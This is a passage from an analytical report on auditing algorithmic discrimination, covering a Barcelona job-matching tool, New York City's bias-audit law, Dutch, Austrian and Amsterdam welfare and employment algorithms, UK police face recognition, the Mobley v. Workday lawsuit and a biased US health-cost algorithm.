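| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men in part-time and low-paid work and worse elsewhere. Counting hires hides this difference because a part-time job at €12,000 counts the same as a full-time one at €30,000. The vacancies matched to women also had a lower average minimum salary, €16,492 compared with €17,639 for men. Women's vacancies paid less in 15 of 20 sectors, and the gap was statistically significant in 12 of them. It was largest in internet and technology, at about €2,000.

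Shortlisting changed the share of women considerably in some sectors. Women made up 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies in real estate and architecture but 14.6% of those shortlisted. Their share also fell significantly in three other sectors and rose in health care, where they were already the majority. It did not change significantly in the other fifteen sectors.

The gap between the sexes was widest among candidates aged 46 to 55, with 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men shortlisted. The rate for non-binary candidates was 3.5%, or ten of only 285 entries. No non-binary candidates reached an employer, but even Spanish candidates did so only about once in 200 entries, and at that rate one would expect only one or two among 285.

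None of the nearly half a million entries were for people aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Employers' demands or analysts' use of the age filter might have excluded them, but discrimination alone would be unlikely to exclude every one. Galdón-Clavell acknowledges that someone may have cut the data off at a certain age or removed older people during cleaning. The agency should find out why they are missing, because an auditor cannot assess the treatment of a group that is not in the records.

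### Change over time and rival explanations

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall rate also halved, from roughly 18% to 9%, which would have cut the gap to about 3.3 points if women's chances relative to men's had stayed the same. The gap fell further than that, so women's relative position seems to have improved. Assuming similar numbers of men and women, the impact ratio rose from around 0.7 to almost 0.9.

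The cause of the change is unknown. Galdón-Clavell found no record of retraining or deliberate intervention, and suggests that more applicants were competing for each vacancy. Audits in 2017 and 2022 would have led to different conclusions about what was nominally the same system. She argues that deployers should monitor fairness continuously, in addition to periodic audits. The trend supports her, but she works at Eticas.ai, a firm that sells audits, and she used the firm's own method.

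The most serious gap in the data was the lack of any information on candidates' skills or work experience. Without it, the audit could not compare equally qualified men and women. The audit also could not separate the effects of who registered, how TalentClue ranked profiles and whom the analysts chose. Sex was missing from 24% of records.

Education may explain part of the gap between men and women. The agency shortlisted candidates with higher qualifications about 40% less often than high school graduates, perhaps because many vacancies were for entry-level work. Women were a majority of the better-educated candidates but a minority of those with only a secondary certificate, so a preference against overqualified people would lower women's shortlisting rate even if no one considered sex. That might amount to indirect discrimination, but it would need a different remedy than a biased analyst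 would. Galdón-Clavell divided the data by only one or two characteristics at a time, which neither confirms nor rules out this explanation.

The contrast between the hiring totals and the shortlists is better evidence against relying on totals than for her claim that it shows what a model-only audit would miss. The hired shares describe the whole process, including the analysts and employers, and nobody audited the TalentClue model by itself.

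### What the vendor knows and the deployer does not

TalentClue told neither the agency nor the auditor how it matched or ranked candidates, how much weight it gave to different signals, or what its own fairness tests had found, if it ran any. If the agency notices that few women appear on shortlists for engineering jobs, it can check whether analysts pass over the women in the search results, but it cannot examine how the platform chose those results.

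The agency was responsible for some of what it didn't know. It did not record analysts' keywords, use of filters or reasons for rejecting candidates, though it could start recording them without the vendor's help. It also had no record of the profiles that each search left out. Employers held the remaining evidence about whom they hired and why.

The imbalance was different with pymetrics, a vendor whose database showed how the same person fared at several firms, while each employer could see only its own applicants. Pymetrics could also calculate a separate ratio for every client and job. Bommasani and colleagues could study these records only because pymetrics volunteered them, and they worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data. They suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

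The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, to monitor how the systems perform after sale, but providers may not have all the evidence they need. Galdón-Clavell points out that deployers generate much of it, such as records of who reached a shortlist. She recommends that public agencies refuse to buy a system without access to its documentation and test results. Deployers have some time to arrange this access, because a package agreed in May 2026 moved the compliance deadline for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027.

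### What New York City requires

New York City made employers responsible for having their hiring tools audited. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which took effect in July 2023, defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor, who must test the tool for disparate impact. Mayuga (2025), then head of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, told the city council that employers may not use an automated employment decision tool unless it has had such an audit within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that they use the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

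The audit must give impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but it need not cover age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies with it by publishing the figure, though the employer may face a claim under other discrimination laws.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two firms could therefore buy the same scoring software and have different duties. A firm that gives the score 60% of the weight and an interview 40% needs an audit, but one that reverses the weights does not, even though a poor score could still lead it to reject an applicant.

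The prescribed measure can also miss disparities that matter to applicants. For tools that give a score, auditors report the share of each group scoring above the whole sample's median. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply and 250 of each score above the median, so the ratio of the two groups' shares is a perfect 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, and these are 70 men and 30 women, the interview rates are 14% and 6%, a ratio of 0.43. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) lists this mismatch between the metrics and real hiring among the law's main weaknesses.

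### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as job seekers might, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. The sample came mostly from firms that had hired Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouse or restaurant work.

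The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a report may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have put the report where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether the absence of a report is a violation. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Galdón-Clavell later cited the study as finding that 5% of covered employers had posted reports, but no one knows how many employers the law covers.

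Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which raises the suspicion that employers withheld poor results. They have a reason to do so, since a plaintiff could use such results in a discrimination case that would cost far more than the city's fines. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Before the students began their search, one employer in New York had taken down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. This evidence is consistent with selective publication, but it does not show how many audits had poor results.

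By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), had assembled a larger collection of 44 reports containing 116 audits. Of these audits, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. The 53% figure is compatible with the earlier count, because each audit reports many ratios and is included in the 53% if even one is low. The collections also differ in size and date.

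Many audits did not describe what happened at the employer that posted them. The city's rules allow auditors to pool data from different employers and types of job, the practice that concealed the gaps at pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues criticise the city's guidance because its worked example appears to pool all the data. Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies had posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue with seemingly identical results. Readers could rarely tell how much of the data came from the company that posted the audit.

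Auditors may use test data when there is too little real data. About 16% of the reports used test data, and some of those audits tested nothing useful. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which would make almost any tool look unbiased.

Missing answers caused a wider problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several these outnumbered the people who had. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far this could change the results. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate must lie between

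s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

The lower limit assumes that all unknown applicants belonged to the group and failed, and the upper limit assumes that they all belonged to it and succeeded. For example, suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 known applicants from a group, and another 100 people did not answer. The group's selection rate could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. If the most successful group has a rate of 60%, the published ratio is 0.83, but the true ratio could be as low as 0.42.

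By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, because the missing people cannot all belong to every group at once. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Even this lower figure is only the share that could be below 0.8, and the true ratios may be better than the published ones.

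### Enforcement

The city relied mainly on complaints from applicants, who often have no way of knowing that software has scored them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Of the test calls the comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the department responsible. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

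The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including some concerning the auditors' independence, the data they used and whether the results were properly made public. Most of the department's mistakes therefore involved public documents. It had not followed its own procedure when reviewing them or consulted the city's technology office.

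Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to start its own investigations. The comptroller concluded that the department did have this power but seldom used it. The department answered that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. But it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It also would not commit to investigating all 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law and stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

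Sam Levine became the department's commissioner in early 2026 after a career in federal consumer protection, and the mayor has given the department more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells the law firm's clients to expect closer scrutiny of algorithmic decisions and to list their automated hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

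More inspectors could catch employers who publish nothing or use defective data, but they can enforce only the duties in the law. An employer may still post a pooled ratio that gives almost no information about its own applicants. The law also places no duty on the vendor, which often holds the records needed to calculate a more informative ratio. However, a lawsuit against the software company Workday raises the question of whether a vendor can itself be liable for discrimination.

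## Court cases, official inquiries and press investigations

In a discrimination case, judges consider the impact ratio as well as what caused the gap and whether the organisation had a good enough reason for the rule behind it. These questions make the context in which a system was deployed legally relevant. The evidence that lawyers, regulators and journalists gather to answer them is often the most detailed record of how the system behaved in use.

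### From a gap to a finding of discrimination

Disparate impact entered US law in 1971 with *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements excluded black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the work. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled for the workers.

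The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) describes the three steps that a disparate-impact case now follows. Suppose a delivery firm's software marks down applicants with employment gaps, and women pass at 70% of the men's rate. The women must first show that this particular rule caused the difference. In a 1989 case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, the Supreme Court held that it was not enough to show that white workers held most of the better jobs and nonwhite workers held most of the cannery jobs.

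The firm must then show that the rule is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. It will struggle to do so if its own records show that drivers returning from a long break have no more accidents than other drivers. Even if it succeeds, the women can still win by showing that the firm refused an alternative, such as a driving test, that would serve it equally well with a smaller gap between men and women.

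EU directives use a test of proportionality. A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The UK's Equality Act similarly requires a "proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Judges can therefore weigh the harm to the group against the benefit of the rule. If employment gaps predicted accidents very slightly but excluded thousands of mothers, the firm could lose even if the women proposed no perfect substitute for the rule.

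The UK Supreme Court's 2017 judgment in *Essop v Home Office* is useful to people rejected by opaque software. Civil servants had to pass a general skills test before they could be promoted. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at about 40% of the white candidates' rate, and nobody knew why. The court held that the claimants had to show that the test disadvantaged their group, but not why. An applicant who cannot inspect a scoring model would similarly struggle to show why it disadvantages their group.

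Judges and regulators decided most of the best-known European cases about welfare and policing algorithms on grounds other than discrimination, mainly privacy and data protection. A claimant can win such a case without anyone establishing whether the system discriminated.

### Nationality in Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to score applications for childcare benefits, and officials checked the riskiest ones by hand. In July 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The regulator found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. It also objected to the tax authority using nationality to look for organised fraud and keeping unnecessary records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities.

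A parliamentary committee's report that December, *Unprecedented Injustice*, explained why suspicion of fraud did so much damage. Officials treated the benefit as all or nothing, so a parent who could not document a small part of her childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's allowance. The highest administrative court upheld this approach for years. Nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, were wrongly accused of fraud over six years, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

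The regulator's findings are strong evidence of discrimination in the selection of cases, because nationality was an explicit input to the model. They do not establish how many of the 35,000 parents came under suspicion because of the model, since officials also investigated whole childcare agencies and pursued their customers. Removing nationality from the model would have changed who faced a check, but any family with a missing receipt could still have ended up in debt.

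### The SyRI ruling

Another Dutch system, SyRI, combined government records on benefits, taxes, housing and other matters to identify people who might be committing fraud. On February 5, 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but held that the law failed to strike a fair balance between this aim and privacy. The government had not disclosed the risk model or the indicators, so outsiders could not check them.

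The court treated discrimination only as a risk. The authorities had used SyRI in so-called problem districts, and the judges thought it might link people to fraud because they had a low income or a migration background. They could not tell whether the safeguards prevented this, because the model was secret. The case shows that secrecy can make a system unlawful, but it gives no error rates for any group.

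### Austria's job-seeker scores

In 2018, Austria's public employment service, the AMS, published part of its model for estimating each job seeker's chance of finding work. People with a high chance needed little help. The AMS planned to concentrate its more expensive support on the middle group and send people with a low chance to a separate, cheaper form of support.

One published formula estimates the probability that an Austrian job seeker will work for at least three of the next seven months. It starts at 0.10, adds or subtracts points for each characteristic, and converts the sum s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Being a woman subtracts 0.14, being 50 or over subtracts 0.70, and having care duties, which the model counted only for women, subtracts 0.15. The table applies these values to job seekers with no other characteristics that change the score.

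| Job seeker | Sum | Estimated chance of work |
|---|---|---|
| Man under 30 | 0.10 | 52% |
| Woman under 30 | −0.04 | 49% |
| Woman under 30 with care duties | −0.19 | 45% |
| Man of 50 or over | −0.60 | 35% |
| Woman of 50 or over with care duties | −0.89 | 29% |

The AMS defended the deductions as an accurate description of a labour market in which women and older people find it harder to get work. The description may be accurate, but Hellman and Green object to this kind of accuracy. Whether a deduction hurts anyone depends on how support is allocated. A woman gets more help if a deduction moves her from the high group to the middle group, but if it moves her from the middle group to the low group, she loses access to some of the training that might have got her a job.

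The Austrian data protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020 because it lacked a sufficient legal basis. A federal court lifted the ban that December. Three years later the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that decision and sent the case back so that the lower court could establish how far counsellors' decisions depended on the score. None of these rulings determined whether the deduction for women amounted to direct or indirect discrimination.

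### Police face recognition and the match threshold

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, took South Wales Police to court after its cameras scanned crowds in Cardiff while he was there. Software compared the faces with a watchlist. In August 2020, the Court of Appeal held that the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to place the cameras.

The court also found a breach of the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies may affect protected groups. The force had never tried to check, directly or through independent testing, whether the software had an unacceptable bias by race or sex. The manufacturer would not disclose its training data for commercial reasons. The judges held that the force had a duty to find out whether the software was biased and could not leave this to the manufacturer,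 but they did not find that it was biased.

In 2023, the National Physical Laboratory tested face recognition software that South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police used for live scanning. This kind of software gives each pair of images a similarity score, and the police choose the threshold above which a pair counts as a match. A lower threshold finds more wanted people but also produces more false alerts. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false alerts by ethnicity at a threshold of 0.6, but at lower thresholds black people were more likely than others to trigger a false alert.

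The laboratory found a much larger gap in a different system, which police use to search the Police National Database for faces captured by devices such as doorbell cameras. The Home Office published the results in December 2025. When the person in the picture was not in the database, the software still returned a match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. For black women the figure was 9.9%.

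Police chiefs had already learned of the problem and raised the threshold, which reduced the bias. But the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and after forces complained, the chiefs restored the old threshold, according to documents that the Guardian reported. The Home Office said it had bought replacement software that showed no significant bias in tests. The public can therefore learn little from a test of such software unless the police also disclose the threshold they use.

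### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair fraud check

Amsterdam knew about the childcare scandal when it began in 2019 to design Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications. Caseworkers were already choosing which applications to send to investigators, who could demand bank statements and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted a model that would flag fewer people, find more applications with real errors and avoid bias.

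Smart Check is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists its code and ran their tests on its confidential data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the results. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. Its design let staff see how each characteristic affected the score. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided likely proxies such as postcodes.

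The city also carried out human rights and data protection assessments. Its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes several layers of human control. One official would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate, and a third would make the final decision. Staff would be trained not to trust the model too much.

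Deloitte and the city's data protection bodies approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory committee of benefit recipients and advocates, did not. Its criticism led the city to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the experiment. The council argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

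### Choosing a measure of bias

The developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations, so it learned which applications to flag as suspicious from earlier investigators' judgments. The journalists obtained these results for the original model.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
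| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who should not have been (false positive rate) | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The figures imply that investigators considered 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones worth investigating. Because these base rates are so far apart, no adjustment could have equalised every row.

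The city chose the measure in the second row, reasoning that an unnecessary investigation is a burden and that each group should bear the same share of it. The model did badly by this measure in its first test, which used applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged cases, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

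The city then measured bias among its caseworkers in the same way, which few deployers do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to the others. Among applications that had been in order, they did the reverse. This weakened the association in the training data between foreign applicants' characteristics and errors. In tests, the gap by nationality almost disappeared.

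The correction covered only nationality. The original model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and Lighthouse Reports found that they fared relatively worse after the reweighting. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that equal results for migrants overall would not rule out discrimination against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain districts.

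### The live pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model, from April to July according to the register, or June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The bias returned in the other direction, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men and wrongly flagging Dutch nationals more often than others. The model also led to more investigations than before and was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

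The system probably flagged too many people because its threshold suited the training data but was too low for real applicants. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants. A higher threshold could have fixed this. Nobody has explained why the bias reversed. The correction may have been too strong for the people who applied in 2023, or the investigators may have judged real cases differently from test cases.

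Chance may also have played a part. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 88 of 800 women and 72 of 800 men, or 22% more women than men. A gap at least that large would occur in nearly one pilot in five even if the model treated men and women alike.

A comparison with caseworkers on the same applications would have helped. The Pulitzer Center story describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, making a comparison impossible. The two accounts may describe different things, since the register mentions officials checking applications only after the model had labelled them.

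Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. He wanted about another year to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 and later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The project cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

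Applications went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". His objection is reasonable, because the city never tried to correct the caseworkers' bias as it had the model's, but the pilot had given the city no evidence that the model was any better. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing process was discriminatory and added that she and others had always said so.

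### Mobley v. Workday

Amsterdam built its own model, but when an employer buys one, an applicant who suspects discrimination may not know whom to sue. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

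Workday replied that a software vendor is not an employer. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this defence in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Federal discrimination law covers an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated the rejection of applicants to Workday. Lin considered a hypothetical vendor whose tool screens out graduates of historically black colleges without the employers' knowledge. The employers would lack intent, so nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the vendor counted as their agent. She saw no legal basis for treating software differently from a person who reads CVs in an office.

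In May 2025, Judge Lin let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join his age claim, and more than 15,000 people have joined. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) applies a lenient standard, under which the plaintiffs need only plausibly allege that they are in a similar position. It contains no finding that the software is biased.

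It is uncertain whether applicants can bring such a claim. Lin ruled in March 2026 that the federal age discrimination law lets job applicants sue over disparate impact. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing dismisses Workday's contrary argument as weak in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. But two federal appeals courts, in Chicago and Atlanta, have ruled that applicants have no such right. Their decisions do not bind a court in California, and Lin refused in July to let Workday appeal immediately, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported.

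The plaintiffs have struggled to get the data that would settle the matter. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could withhold its bias tests because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, because she found that Workday did not control them. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, advises companies to run bias tests under their lawyers' direction so that the tests stay confidential. This is sensible advice for a defendant, but it means a vendor can advertise its testing while rejected applicants never see the results.

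In November 2026 Workday cited gaps in the evidence when it asked Lin to split up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argued that there was no evidence that its AI had scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age because the data did not include it. It added that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

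That comparison is weaker than it sounds because most applications for most jobs end in rejection or silence. Without selection rates by age, a moderate disadvantage could easily go unnoticed. Bommasani and colleagues could calculate selection rates by race only because pymetrics gave them its records. Lin will hear the motion on March 9, 2027.

The plaintiffs also allege that screening tools can infer illness from medical leave or gaps in employment, which would then act as proxies for disability. In June 2026 Lin allowed one plaintiff to pursue this claim, along with claims under California law based on Workday's design and operation of the software in the state (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). She has not ruled on whether the tools make such inferences.

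### The US federal retreat and the states

The EEOC supported Mobley in its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024). The federal government has since reversed its position on disparate impact. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to avoid relying on it as far as possible, and the Justice Department and the EEOC then dropped it from their civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

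The Office of Legal Counsel argued in an opinion of June 9, 2026 that if employers are liable for unequal results, they will make decisions by race to avoid being sued, and that the Constitution forbids the government to push them into it. The opinion's main example is New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in 2009.

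The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination, and it reinterprets all three steps accordingly. Plaintiffs would need strong evidence that the particular practice caused the disparity. Employers would need only a rational business purpose, and tests and educational requirements would be presumed job-related. Any alternative would have to serve the employer equally well, including on cost. The delivery firm could defend its rule on employment gaps by arguing that recent experience is plausibly useful, and it would need no data on accidents.

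The presumption is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. The opinion presumes that requirements such as high school graduation are related to the job, although the Supreme Court rejected such a requirement in 1971. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination in that case, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. But the Supreme Court had accepted the finding that there was no such intent and based its decision on the consequences of the requirements. In 1991, Congress also made employers responsible for proving business necessity, and a presumption in their favour removes much of that burden.

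Lawyers disagree about whom the opinion binds. National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds all federal agencies, while Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC. The opinion does not bind courts, and Djuric (2026), in *US federal*, warns employers that it will not protect them from private lawsuits or state enforcement. Mobley's lawsuit can therefore continue, and his age and disability claims fall outside Title VII anyway.

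Several states have moved in the opposite direction. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected characteristics. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, make an employer's anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to its defence. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), a Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 prevents employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

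Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was more ambitious than New York City's law, which requires hiring audits but no particular result. As passed, the Colorado act required deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in areas such as jobs, loans and housing, to assess their systems every year, and to offer an appeal against adverse decisions. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026.

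### What the EU AI Act asks of deployers

The EU AI Act leaves existing discrimination law in place and adds duties for organisations that use high-risk systems, which it calls deployers. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, deciding eligibility for public benefits and many kinds of police work. Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent staff, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they control the input data, they must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

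Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies and some private deployers, such as lenders that score borrowers, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment must identify the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to them and what the deployer will do if harm occurs. The Act sets no maximum gap in error rates between groups. These duties were due to start in August 2026 but now start on December 2, 2027.

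Amsterdam had already done most of this voluntarily. Its assessments before the pilot did not predict the reversal, which the city found only by monitoring live results. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts argues that discrimination can only really be determined after it has occurred. If she is right, a deployer that assesses a system well but neglects monitoring will miss the problems that matter most.

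### How failures come to dominate the record

People rarely sue over a system that works well, and journalists have little reason to spend months investigating one. Suppose 100 cities each use a fraud-detection model, and ten of the models are badly biased. If reporters publish investigations of five of those ten and one of the other 90, five of the six published cases will involve a badly biased model, although only 10% of all the models are badly biased.

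Secrecy distorts the record in the other direction. Lighthouse Reports spent two years trying to get the data and code for an earlier investigation of a European city's welfare model. Rotterdam told its reporters that it had never tested whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's family benefits agency said it had never audited its own. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says Amsterdam disclosed its documents immediately because it was confident that its system was fair. Settlements or legal privilege may keep other failures hidden.

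Court cases and investigations are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often AI systems discriminate. They are much better at establishing how discrimination can happen, because judges and inquiries can compel officials to produce documents and explain their decisions. Without the regulator's investigation, the Dutch parents could not have proved that the model used nationality. Researchers who want to estimate how common such problems are need records of everyone a system scored and what happened to them afterwards. Hospitals are among the few institutions that routinely keep both.

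## Clinical algorithms checked against patient records

Hospital records contain both the score that software gave a patient and the patient's later diagnoses, test results and bills, so researchers can compare the score with how ill the patient turned out to be.

### A health score that predicted spending

Many US health systems run care-management programmes for people with complicated illnesses. Patients who join get dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose candidates. By industry estimates in 2019, such tools scored about 200 million people a year.

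Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the largest of these tools at an academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict the cost of their care in the next. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

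Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had higher blood pressure, less well controlled diabetes, worse kidney function and more severe anaemia.

Yet the tool's cost predictions were well calibrated. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, black patients later had average costs of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

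Spending is a poor proxy for need when some people have less access to care. Care for black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues list other likely causes, including difficulty attending appointments because of transport, jobs or child care, distrust of the health system rooted in past abuses, and doctors who treat black patients differently. The hospital spent less on specialists and inpatient surgery for black patients and more on emergency visits and dialysis, which fits a pattern of late treatment. The researchers could not establish how much each cause contributed.

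### What a different target would change

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing relatively healthy white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker black patients just below it, one pair at a time, until the next pair were equally ill. This raised the black share of patients automatically identified for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

No real tool could be expected to reach 46.5%, because the swaps relied on illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a tool can only predict. For a more realistic test, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

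| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict illness nearly doubled the share of black patients in the top group. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money. But these programmes mainly work by preventing medical crises, and the evidence Obermeyer and colleagues cite does not show that they reduce costs overall.

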